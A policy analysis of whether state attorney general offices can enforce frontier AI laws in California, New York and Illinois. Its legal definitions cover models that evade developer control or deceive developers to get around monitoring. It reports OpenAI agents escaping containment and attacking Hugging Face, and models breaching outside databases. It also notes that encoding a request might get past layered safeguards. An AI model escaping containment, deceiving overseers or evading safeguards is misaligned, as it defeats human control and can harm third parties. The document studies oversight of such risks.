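# Can state offices built to enforce consumer AI laws also oversee frontier AI developers?

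## What consumer AI laws and frontier AI laws ask of their enforcers

Two kinds of state law in the United States apply to companies that build or use AI. Consumer AI laws protect people from deception, discrimination and other harm caused by AI products or by decisions software makes about them. Some are general statutes on false advertising or civil rights that are decades older than the technology. Others cover particular uses of AI. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) listed companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making among the subjects of state bills.

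Frontier AI laws are newer and much narrower than consumer AI laws. They require the companies that train the most capable models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

All three states assigned lawsuits over the main duties in these laws to the attorney general, whose office already enforces the consumer laws. Offices that have long handled misleading advertisements and unfair lending must therefore also handle claims about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over software. How far their existing lawyers, investigators and technical staff can do that depends first on what each kind of law requires them to prove.

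### How an attorney general proves deception and discrimination

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California, New York and Illinois, so the office does not answer to the governor. It defends the state in court, advises state agencies and sues on behalf of the public. Unlike a private plaintiff, who normally sues over a personal loss, an attorney general can sue in the name of the people for an order that stops a practice, money returned to customers, and civil penalties, which are fines that require no criminal conviction. One section of New York's business law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 743*, lets a court halt a violation at the attorney general's request without proof that anyone was hurt. Before suing, an attorney general can usually subpoena documents and testimony.

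The wording of deception statutes varies by state, but a claim has two core elements. The company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead a reasonable person, and the misleading part must have been material, meaning that it could affect the listener's decisions, such as whether to buy. The state generally does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A company might advertise a chatbot to parents as safe for children even though its own tests show that the chatbot often gives children dangerous advice. Investigators would need the advertisement, the test results, and an argument that parents care about the difference. Emails showing when managers saw the results would help. Someone on the state's side would have to understand the tests, but the other evidence is the kind that consumer lawyers also gather in cases about mattresses and loans. New York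 State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023), a section of the state's consumer protection statute, caps the penalty at $5,000 per violation. That is a small sum for a technology company unless a court counts each sale or customer as a separate violation.

Discrimination claims come in two forms. In a claim of unequal treatment, the state argues that a company treated someone worse because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic, and the case depends on the company's reasons. In a claim of unequal outcomes, which lawyers call disparate impact, the company may have had no bad motive. Not every anti-discrimination statute allows this second kind of claim. Where one does, the plaintiff usually begins by showing that a specific practice produces worse results for one group. The company may then answer that the practice serves a legitimate need, such as predicting how well someone will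 do the job. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have served that need.

The first step is statistical. Suppose an employer's screening software passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's. A rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of an adverse impact. An analyst would also check whether chance could explain the gap. If the software passed men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear in about one sample in a hundred. An analyst can do all of this with records of who applied and who passed, without examining the model itself. Explaining why the gap arises, or finding the better alternative, can take more technical work.

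### What the three frontier AI laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. California's is SB 53; *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

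Older summaries of the New York law are unreliable because the legislature rewrote it after the governor had signed it. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. It also adopted California's revenue test for deciding which companies have the heaviest duties.

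All three laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that, because the thresholds match, a developer covered by the California or New York law will almost certainly be covered by the Illinois one too if it operates there.

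Only large frontier developers face penalties for breaking the main duties; smaller ones also have duties but face no fine for breaking them. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) pointed out this gap in New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the penalty clauses in California and Illinois have the same limit.

These laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes chatbots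 that harm users one at a time, however many they harm, and software that discriminates. It therefore barely overlaps with the harms that consumer offices usually pursue.

A large frontier developer's central duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

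None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk or names the tests a developer must run. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can then hold it to them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Enforcers must therefore apply a different standard to each company, and a vague framework is harder to break than a specific one. New York's wording is slightly stronger. California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

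Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one. Every frontier developer's report must cover basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in the technical document, often called a system card, that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

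Some of the risk comes from models that developers use internally, either before releasing them or without ever doing so. The laws therefore require large frontier developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

Incident reports have the tightest deadlines. A critical safety incident is any of four events:

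- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

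Only the last kind of incident can occur without harm, and it is also the hardest to recognize. A theft of model weights does not count unless someone has been hurt as a result. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

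Finally, the laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A claim under these provisions is close to an ordinary consumer deception claim, but the state does not have to connect the statement to a consumer or a purchase. Honest belief is generally no defense to a consumer deception claim, but under the frontier laws a developer is not liable if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. To defeat this defense, the state's lawyers may need to show what a reasonable developer would have concluded from the evidence it had.

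Under the penalty clauses in California and New York, an enforcer must prove that a large frontier developer failed to publish or send a compliant document, made a forbidden statement, failed to report an incident, or departed from its own framework. Illinois adds failure to obtain the yearly independent audit that its law requires. An enforcer can easily show that a document is missing, but proving a departure from the framework is harder because the state has to find out what the company did internally and compare it with what the company promised, often in technical terms.

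Redactions make the comparison harder. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the state has no explicit right to see them on request. An enforcer would presumably have to use general investigative powers to get them.

### Who receives the documents, writes the rules and sues

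The states differ most in how they divide the work among agencies.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
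| Recipient of internal-use summaries | OES | Same office | Emergency management agency |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Power to write rules | OES, only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | Same office, broad power | No general power in the Act |
| Who may sue over the main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
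| Fees on large frontier developers | None | Share of administrative costs | Share of administrative costs |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

In California, OES, the state's disaster-response agency, receives the confidential reports, but the attorney general is the one who sues. OES must review incident reports from developers and may pass them to other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require it to send them to the attorney general. Whistleblowers can report directly to the attorney general. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and SB 53 does not assign any agency to read them.

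New York gives more of the work to one office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which administers the RAISE Act within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, as appropriate, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. It can fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to register, but the larger penalties require a suit by the attorney general. The attorney general's own AI unit dates only from November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois avoids some of these hand-offs by having developers send incident reports to both its emergency management agency and the attorney general.

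Legislators in all three states considered a larger role for the attorney general. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts of the California bill would have let the attorney general rewrite key definitions, such as "frontier model." Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides. New York's original text, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have required developers to send their safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. In Illinois, a separate bill, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, came closest to creating a single office for consumer and frontier matters. It would have had the attorney general set up one system for reporting incidents with both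 frontier models and chatbots.

The power to write rules matters because the statutes give little detail. An agency with that power can specify what a document must contain before a dispute reaches court. New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) gives DIGIT this power and also lets it consider new requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. California has no such agency. If its attorney general thinks a framework lacks the detail needed to comply, a judge will have to decide with little guidance beyond the statute's text.

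Federal policy could change the division of work again. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The California and New York laws also let developers follow an equivalent, state-approved federal standard for incident reporting, and the Illinois law lets them do so for the whole Act. When Davis Polk reviewed the final RAISE Act, no federal standard for incident reporting existed.

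### The five parts of enforcement capacity

Whether an office can do this work depends on its enforcement capacity, which consists of legal powers, staff, expertise, access to information and money. Capacity transfers when an office can use what it built for one kind of law to enforce another. Some parts can transfer without the others, so an office may have every legal power it needs but no one with the expertise to interpret the evidence.

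State enforcers have only the legal powers that legislatures give them. They can now sue under the frontier laws in all three states. Legislatures gave the power to write rules to DIGIT in New York and, in a narrow form, to OES in California.

An office needs enough staff hours as well as the right job titles. A litigator can move from a chatbot case to a frontier case, but that leaves one fewer lawyer on the chatbot case. Staff also need the right expertise. Some offices employ technologists (computer scientists, engineers or data analysts) to support their lawyers. A technologist who can run the hiring comparison above may not be able to judge a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including dangerous things, when someone tries to get its best performance.

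The two kinds of law may differ most in how enforcers get information. Consumer offices learn a great deal from complaints. Customers won't complain about a model that only the developer's staff can use, so the state depends on the developer's summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers to learn about risks from internal use. New York's law has no whistleblower clause of its own.

Funding for oversight also comes from different sources. New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the law, and the fees go to the agencies that administer it. California's SB 53 charges developers no fee, so oversight there depends largely on the ordinary state budget. Illinois also puts penalties into a fund of the attorney general's office, but that money arrives only after a successful case. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the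 smallest company that can incur one.

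## The case that consumer enforcers can oversee frontier developers

Attorneys general already treat AI as their responsibility. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 urged Congress not to stop states from passing or enforcing AI laws (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah chair a task force on AI. *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, predicts that states will find creative ways to apply their existing deception statutes to AI. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Benesch, describes attorneys general as the country's leading AI enforcers. A commentary in Lawfare argued that their enforcement of existing law offers the best chance of protecting consumers without unduly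 slowing innovation.

All of this concerns consumers, and hardly anyone seems to have argued in print that the same offices can oversee how developers handle catastrophic risk. But at least one attorney general, California's Rob Bonta, acts as if his office can. Cheng (2026), in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that Bonta called OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office." Bonta said the office was looking at an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack did no serious damage, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

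The rest of the case for transfer comes mostly from the text of the frontier laws and from the way consumer offices already work.

### Most violations involve a missing or misleading statement

The best argument that consumer enforcers can oversee frontier developers follows from the penalty clauses in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), though the argument appears to have no published advocate. The bill penalizes developers for withholding information, misleading people or breaking a published promise, but not for building a dangerous model. In most kinds of case, an attorney general can therefore win by proving what the company said and did, without proving how dangerous a model is. Cases over unreported incidents can be an exception, because the state may have to show that a model's behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

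For decades, consumer regulators have sued companies for breaking their own privacy policies, without having to say what a good policy would contain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, brought such a case against the website host GeoCities in 1998, and states have since brought similar ones under their own statutes. Like a privacy policy, a frontier AI framework is a published promise. It is in some ways easier to enforce, because the developer has to publish it and the state can penalize a departure from it without showing that anyone relied on it.

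The fines are small for companies of this size. Kwame Raoul, the Illinois attorney general, conceded to CBS News that one could argue $3 million is not enough, and called it a first step. Older consumer statutes may give enforcers more options. SB 53 provides for a fine and does not mention a court order to make a developer stop, but it leaves intact remedies under other laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law. That law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as deceptive ones and lets the attorney general ask for such an order. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators wrote it broadly so that it would reach new kinds of misleading behavior. If a court accepted a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice, the state could get an order as well as a fine. A separate deception claim under the older law would also avoid SB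 53's good-faith defense, but the state would then have to show that the statement was likely to mislead the public.

New York's FAIR Business Act widened the state's consumer statute. The attorney general no longer has to show that conduct was "consumer-oriented" and can protect businesses and nonprofits as well as individuals, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). A developer that misled a bank or a hospital chain about a model's safety could therefore also face a claim under that statute.

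The main objection is that a developer can avoid making false statements by making fewer statements. In the online discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant predicted that the law's ban on false statements would discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all, which seems plausible for interviews and blog posts. Legislators did reduce the danger to honest speakers by amending the bill to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

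Developers will find it much harder to stay silent in the documents that the laws require, because omitting a required subject or test result is itself a violation. Selective disclosure is risky too, because the laws forbid misleading statements as well as false ones. Suppose a developer reports a test in which its model failed to help novices plan a biological attack, but omits a later test in which the model succeeded. The state could have a case even if every published word were true. A developer also cannot quietly weaken an existing framework, because outsiders can compare the old and new versions.

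A developer can still write a framework that mentions every subject and commits the company to very little. New York addresses this problem best because the text published by the New York State Senate requires detail, and DIGIT can make rules specifying how much. From 2028, Illinois will also have an auditor's account to compare with the developer's own. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that developers must send the attorney general a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The problem is most serious in California, which has neither the rulemaking power nor the audit.

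### Investigators know how to get internal records

State offices are used to suing companies that know far more about the facts than they do. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States’ Tech Hiring Push* (2025) describes how enforcement staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency, which is separate from the attorney general's office, close that gap in privacy cases. In recent actions against the carmaker Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder, the agency went beyond reading privacy policies and examined how the companies' systems handled customers' requests. The agency's Michael Macko thought the best way to do this was with "a team of attorneys and technologists." Applying this account to frontier AI is an inference.

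A case about a framework could proceed in much the same way. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for help with cyberattacks, and to have a committee review the results, before giving employees wide access to the model. Investigators would subpoena the test results, the committee's minutes and the logs that show when employees got that access. If they got it on March 1 and the committee first met on March 20, the developer broke its promise. A lawyer can establish that without judging the quality of the test. Employees would have to explain under oath, in pretrial depositions, why nobody waited for the review. If the case depended on the quality of the test, the state could hire an outside expert, as it would in a case about a drug or a car engine.

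Offices can also hire technical staff or borrow them. Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, seven attorneys general and the California Privacy Protection Agency agreed to share staff and resources on privacy cases, Bloomberg Government reported. The seven included California's attorney general but not New York's or Illinois's.

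Insiders may matter more than any of this. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that included the company's research on teenage users. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation that November, and dozens of states sued the company, now Meta, in October 2023. The California Attorney General, whose office has sued both Meta and TikTok, says that social media companies know of serious harms to young people and do not tell consumers. A case against a frontier developer could rest on a similar gap between what its own researchers found and what it published.

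SB 53 makes it easier for such insiders to come forward. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general. A developer must tell these employees about their rights. If one of them shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the law defines these employees narrowly, so an engineer who works on another part of the model and happens to see a violation would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

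This method is slow, and a fine imposed after a catastrophe is of little use. Nearly two years passed between the announcement of the Meta investigation and the lawsuit, while frontier developers now release new models every few months. In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Paper on State AGs and Federalist Technology Regulation*, the legal scholar Matthew Gaske credits deception statutes with limiting early harms from consumer technology but acknowledges that enforcement takes time.

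Defenders of the method can reply that the frontier laws give investigators an earlier start. These laws require incident reports and internal-use summaries, and consumer companies rarely have to send the state anything similar. New York also requires each large frontier developer to name three contacts, who must receive inquiries from DIGIT and other government offices. In an urgent case, an attorney general relying on older consumer statutes could ask a judge for a temporary order before trial. These provisions would help an office open a case sooner, provided the agency receiving the reports passes them on, but they do much less to shorten the months of document review and legal argument that follow.

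### Attorneys general already judge technical claims

In the best-known example, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, in September 2024. The company sold software that used generative AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Its marketing cited a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Paxton said an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate." The state did not need a statute about AI to bring the case. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the state relied on its general consumer protection law.

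Pieces agreed to explain in its advertising what its metrics meant or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company told HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, that its stated rate was accurate and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also said the settlement was not financial, Healthcare Dive reported.

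Evaluating a rate like this takes more knowledge of statistics than of how AI works. If reviewers read 100,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding one. An investigator can ask how many summaries the company checked, who checked them and what counted as severe. If the company checked only a few thousand, it had too little evidence for its claim, whatever the true rate was. The same questions apply when a developer reports how often its model refused to help with a weapon.

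The Pieces case is still a fairly weak precedent. Neither the settlement nor a court resolved the disagreement about the number. The case also involved software whose summaries a doctor can check against the patient's chart. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model would help a determined attacker build a weapon.

Data-security cases are closer to what the frontier laws require, because enforcers must judge a company's precautions. Many state laws require companies to protect personal information with "reasonable" security and leave the word largely undefined. A breach alone doesn't prove that security was unreasonable, since hackers can also break into a careful company. Enforcers look at how sensitive the data was, which weaknesses the company knew about, what it would have cost to fix them and what published security standards recommended. Kamala Harris, then California's attorney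 general, made the test more concrete in a 2016 report on data breaches. She did not have to invent a technical standard, because specialists at the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, had already published a list of 20 security controls. Harris wrote that a company that failed to adopt all the controls relevant to it lacked reasonable security.

A company's own rules are often the most useful evidence. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used. Its security team ordered staff to fix it within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had fixed every affected system. Hackers then used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay states $175 million as part of a larger settlement. The states needed technical help to trace the attack, but any lawyer could understand that the company had not carried out its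 own order. Proving that a developer failed to follow its frontier AI framework can involve the same kind of evidence.

Security enforcers, however, had published standards and years of breaches to learn from. Frontier AI has no equally settled list of controls, and the new laws are meant to let enforcers act before there is evidence from a catastrophe. Supporters of transfer can answer that enforcers mostly won't have to decide what is reasonable, because the frontier laws hold each developer to its own framework. A framework must also explain how the developer uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices, so enforcers could adopt those standards as they mature, much as Harris did. Until then, an attorney general who has to rebut a good-faith defense will depend heavily on expert witnesses, and the two sides' experts may well disagree.

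### The same companies answer to both kinds of law

Several of the companies that train frontier models also sell chatbots to the public, so consumer offices already deal with them. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to major AI companies in December 2025 with concerns about chatbots. California sued OpenAI in 2026. An office that investigates such a company learns who approves a release, where employees keep test results and what the internal documents are called. It would not have to relearn this for a frontier case.

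No one seems to have published a defense of the claim that consumer enforcers can oversee frontier developers, but New York has organized its new unit as if they can. The attorney general's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will handle digital scams and privacy threats, enforce the RAISE Act and, from June 2027, enforce new chatbot protections for children, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also help develop policy on emerging technology.

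An office may learn about the wrong part of the company from a consumer case. A chatbot investigation leads mainly to product managers, marketing staff and the people who handle child safety, while the frontier laws cover capability evaluations, the security of model weights and models that only employees can use. Courts also often issue protective orders that restrict the use of a company's confidential documents to the case in which it produced them. In a combined unit, a steady flow of complaints about scams could crowd out frontier work.

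Some of the records relevant to consumer enforcement and frontier oversight overlap. A system card may describe both a chatbot's ordinary safety tests and the assessments of catastrophic risk, and the same executives may approve the release after seeing both sets of results. The state can ask for a protective order that lets it use the records for other law enforcement purposes. Even if a judge refuses, investigators who have worked through one set of the company's files will know better what to request in the next subpoena.

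## The case that the skills differ too much

Some state legislators doubt that their own agencies understand AI. In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, proposed SB 69, which would make the attorney general build a program of in-house AI expertise. In a statement included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69* (2025), McNerney wrote that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise" to understand the technology fully. The committee's summary of the bill lists AI's applications, its risks and civil rights among the subjects the program would cover, but does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

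Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, asked how California could recruit people to oversee such complex technology on state salaries while facing what they put at a $60 billion budget deficit. OpenAI, itself a frontier developer, argues for federal oversight in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), citing the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computers, and specialists in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense. OpenAI is not neutral, since it would gain from answering to one government instead of several, but the federal government does have those resources.

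The most detailed criticism of state capacity comes from a supporter of stronger oversight. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a self-described "AI safety guy," argues that the federal government has "orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity" than the states.

These critics all compare states with the federal government and say little about consumer offices. But a shortage of expertise should matter most in an office whose staff gained their experience dealing with scams and biased software.

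### Harm that has happened and harm that might

Consumer offices mostly investigate harm that has already happened to many people. If a lender's software wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, some of them complain. Staff can count the rejections, estimate what they cost and, after a settlement, check whether the complaints stop. Staff who do this for years learn which warning signs matter.

The catastrophes that the frontier laws cover would be rare, and perhaps none will ever happen. An office has to act before anyone is harmed, so its evidence has to come from tests and predictions. It would also have trouble noticing its own mistakes. If it accepts a weak framework and nothing goes wrong for three years, it can't easily tell whether the developer was careful or lucky.

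In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) urged policymakers to use this sort of evidence. They recommended modeling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, in addition to evidence of observed harms. They also acknowledged that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. They took this as a reason to generate more evidence, but a critic could equally take it as a reason to doubt that a state lawyer could tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

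Ball and Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew what reasonable safety standards for general-purpose AI models would be, or fully understood how to implement them. Car accidents are easier to judge because engineers understand how cars fail. When a car hits a pedestrian, investigators can tell whether the brakes failed or the driver was distracted.

The contrast between harm that has already happened and harm that might happen has weakened since then. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorization. Events like these give investigators logs, victims and a date, much as a data breach does. They are far less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a risk for which there may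 be no near miss to study before a disaster.

### Three hundred applicants and three hundred tests

Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply for jobs, and an employer's screening software passes 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The women's pass rate is 67% of the men's, well below the 80% set by the four-fifths rule of thumb. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide in about one sample in 2,000. The employer may still have a lawful reason for the gap, but an analyst with 300 ordinary records can be confident that chance doesn't explain it.

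Suppose a developer sends a model 300 requests for help with a weapon, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. But a model that failed once in every 1,000 requests would still refuse all 300 about 74% of the time, and if attackers sent it 100,000 such requests, it would help them about 100 times.

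Showing a lower failure rate takes far more tests, because the number of tests needed, all without a failure, is roughly three divided by the claimed rate. The same rule applied to Pieces Technologies' claim about hallucinations. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. If an expert spent ten minutes judging each answer, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years for one full-time employee. Software can grade answers much faster, but a reviewer then has to ask how often it misses a dangerous one.

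The method for finding discrimination cannot solve this problem because it compares how often something happened to two groups, so it needs events to count. If two models each pass all 300 of their tests, the ratio of their failure rates is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

An employer's files list the people whose treatment is in dispute, whereas a developer's tests cover only the attacks that its testers thought of, and real attackers look for the ones they missed. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but testers learn much less from 3 million rewordings of one request than from 3 million different attacks. Even a perfect score on 3 million tests might therefore not justify the claim.

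Developers can try to reduce the number of tests they need by relying on several safeguards at once. Suppose one filter screens users' requests, the model itself refuses dangerous ones, and another filter screens its answers. If each safeguard misses 1% of attacks, and the misses are unrelated, all three miss only one attack in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). About 900 tests, 300 for each safeguard, would then seem to be enough, instead of 3 million. But a single trick, such as writing the request in code, might get past all three. A statistician can multiply the rates, but judging whether the safeguards would fail together takes someone who knows how they work and how people have beaten similar ones.

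### What a reviewer has to know

Evaluating a model's capabilities can require experts from several fields. A biologist may have to decide whether a model's correct answer about laboratory work removes a real obstacle for an attacker or just repeats textbook material. A security specialist may have to judge whether a cyberattack that worked on a test network would also work on a well-defended bank.

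It takes someone who has trained models to judge whether the testers got the model's best performance, since a model may do far better with extra training, better tools or more attempts. For example, a developer might report that its model completed a cyberattack in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, and an attacker may well be able to make that many.

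Few people have the expertise to oversee frontier AI developers, and many of them work for those developers. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, concluded that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI while the government tries to catch up. It also found that the private sector lacks national security expertise. Reviewing weapons risks requires both kinds of expertise, and a consumer office has had little reason to hire for either.

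State offices may never see some relevant evidence. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers, as appropriate, but does not mention state enforcers. An attorney general could therefore read a developer's public claim about a model without knowing that a federal test had contradicted it. Some state security officials hold federal clearances, but federal agencies decide who gets one. Even then, a state could not use classified results in open court without federal consent.

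Unclassified results can be dangerous too. A full record of a model's answers about a pathogen might help a reader build a weapon. Consumer offices know how to protect medical files and trade secrets, and judges can seal court records, but a leak of those files would not normally carry that risk. An office that holds records of dangerous answers needs stronger security and may have to withhold them from some of the outside experts it wants to consult.

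### How a weak review could mislead

Bullock's sharpest criticism concerns the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The law requires auditors to be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but developers pay them, and the state has no explicit power to write rules making these requirements precise. Bullock expects auditors to compete by giving developers as little trouble as possible, until only the uncertain threat of later lawsuits would discourage a developer from hiring an auditor who approves everything. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed but that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing program for out-of-state technology companies.

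California has a similar problem with frameworks. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a document that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms, with less detail than competitors usually provide. New York's DIGIT can write rules, but Bullock doubts that a financial regulator could apply them to California software companies as rigorously as the US Department of Commerce could.

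A weak review can do more harm than no review if people mistake it for a strong one. Suppose an office without the right experts checks that a framework covers all ten required subjects and raises no objection. The developer can then tell customers, investors and legislators that the state has looked at its safety plans, and those groups may worry less than they should.

Something like this happened with Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported in 2009 that the agency had examined or investigated Madoff's business several times without uncovering the fraud, partly because it had assigned inexperienced staff. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff cited those examinations to reassure them.

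The SEC is a federal agency that specializes in investments, so the episode is also a reason not to assume that a federal review would be competent. The risk of false reassurance also depends partly on what officials say about their work. An attorney general who says only that a company published the required documents gives the public less false reassurance than one who calls its models safe. None of the three frontier laws requires an enforcer to certify that a model is safe.

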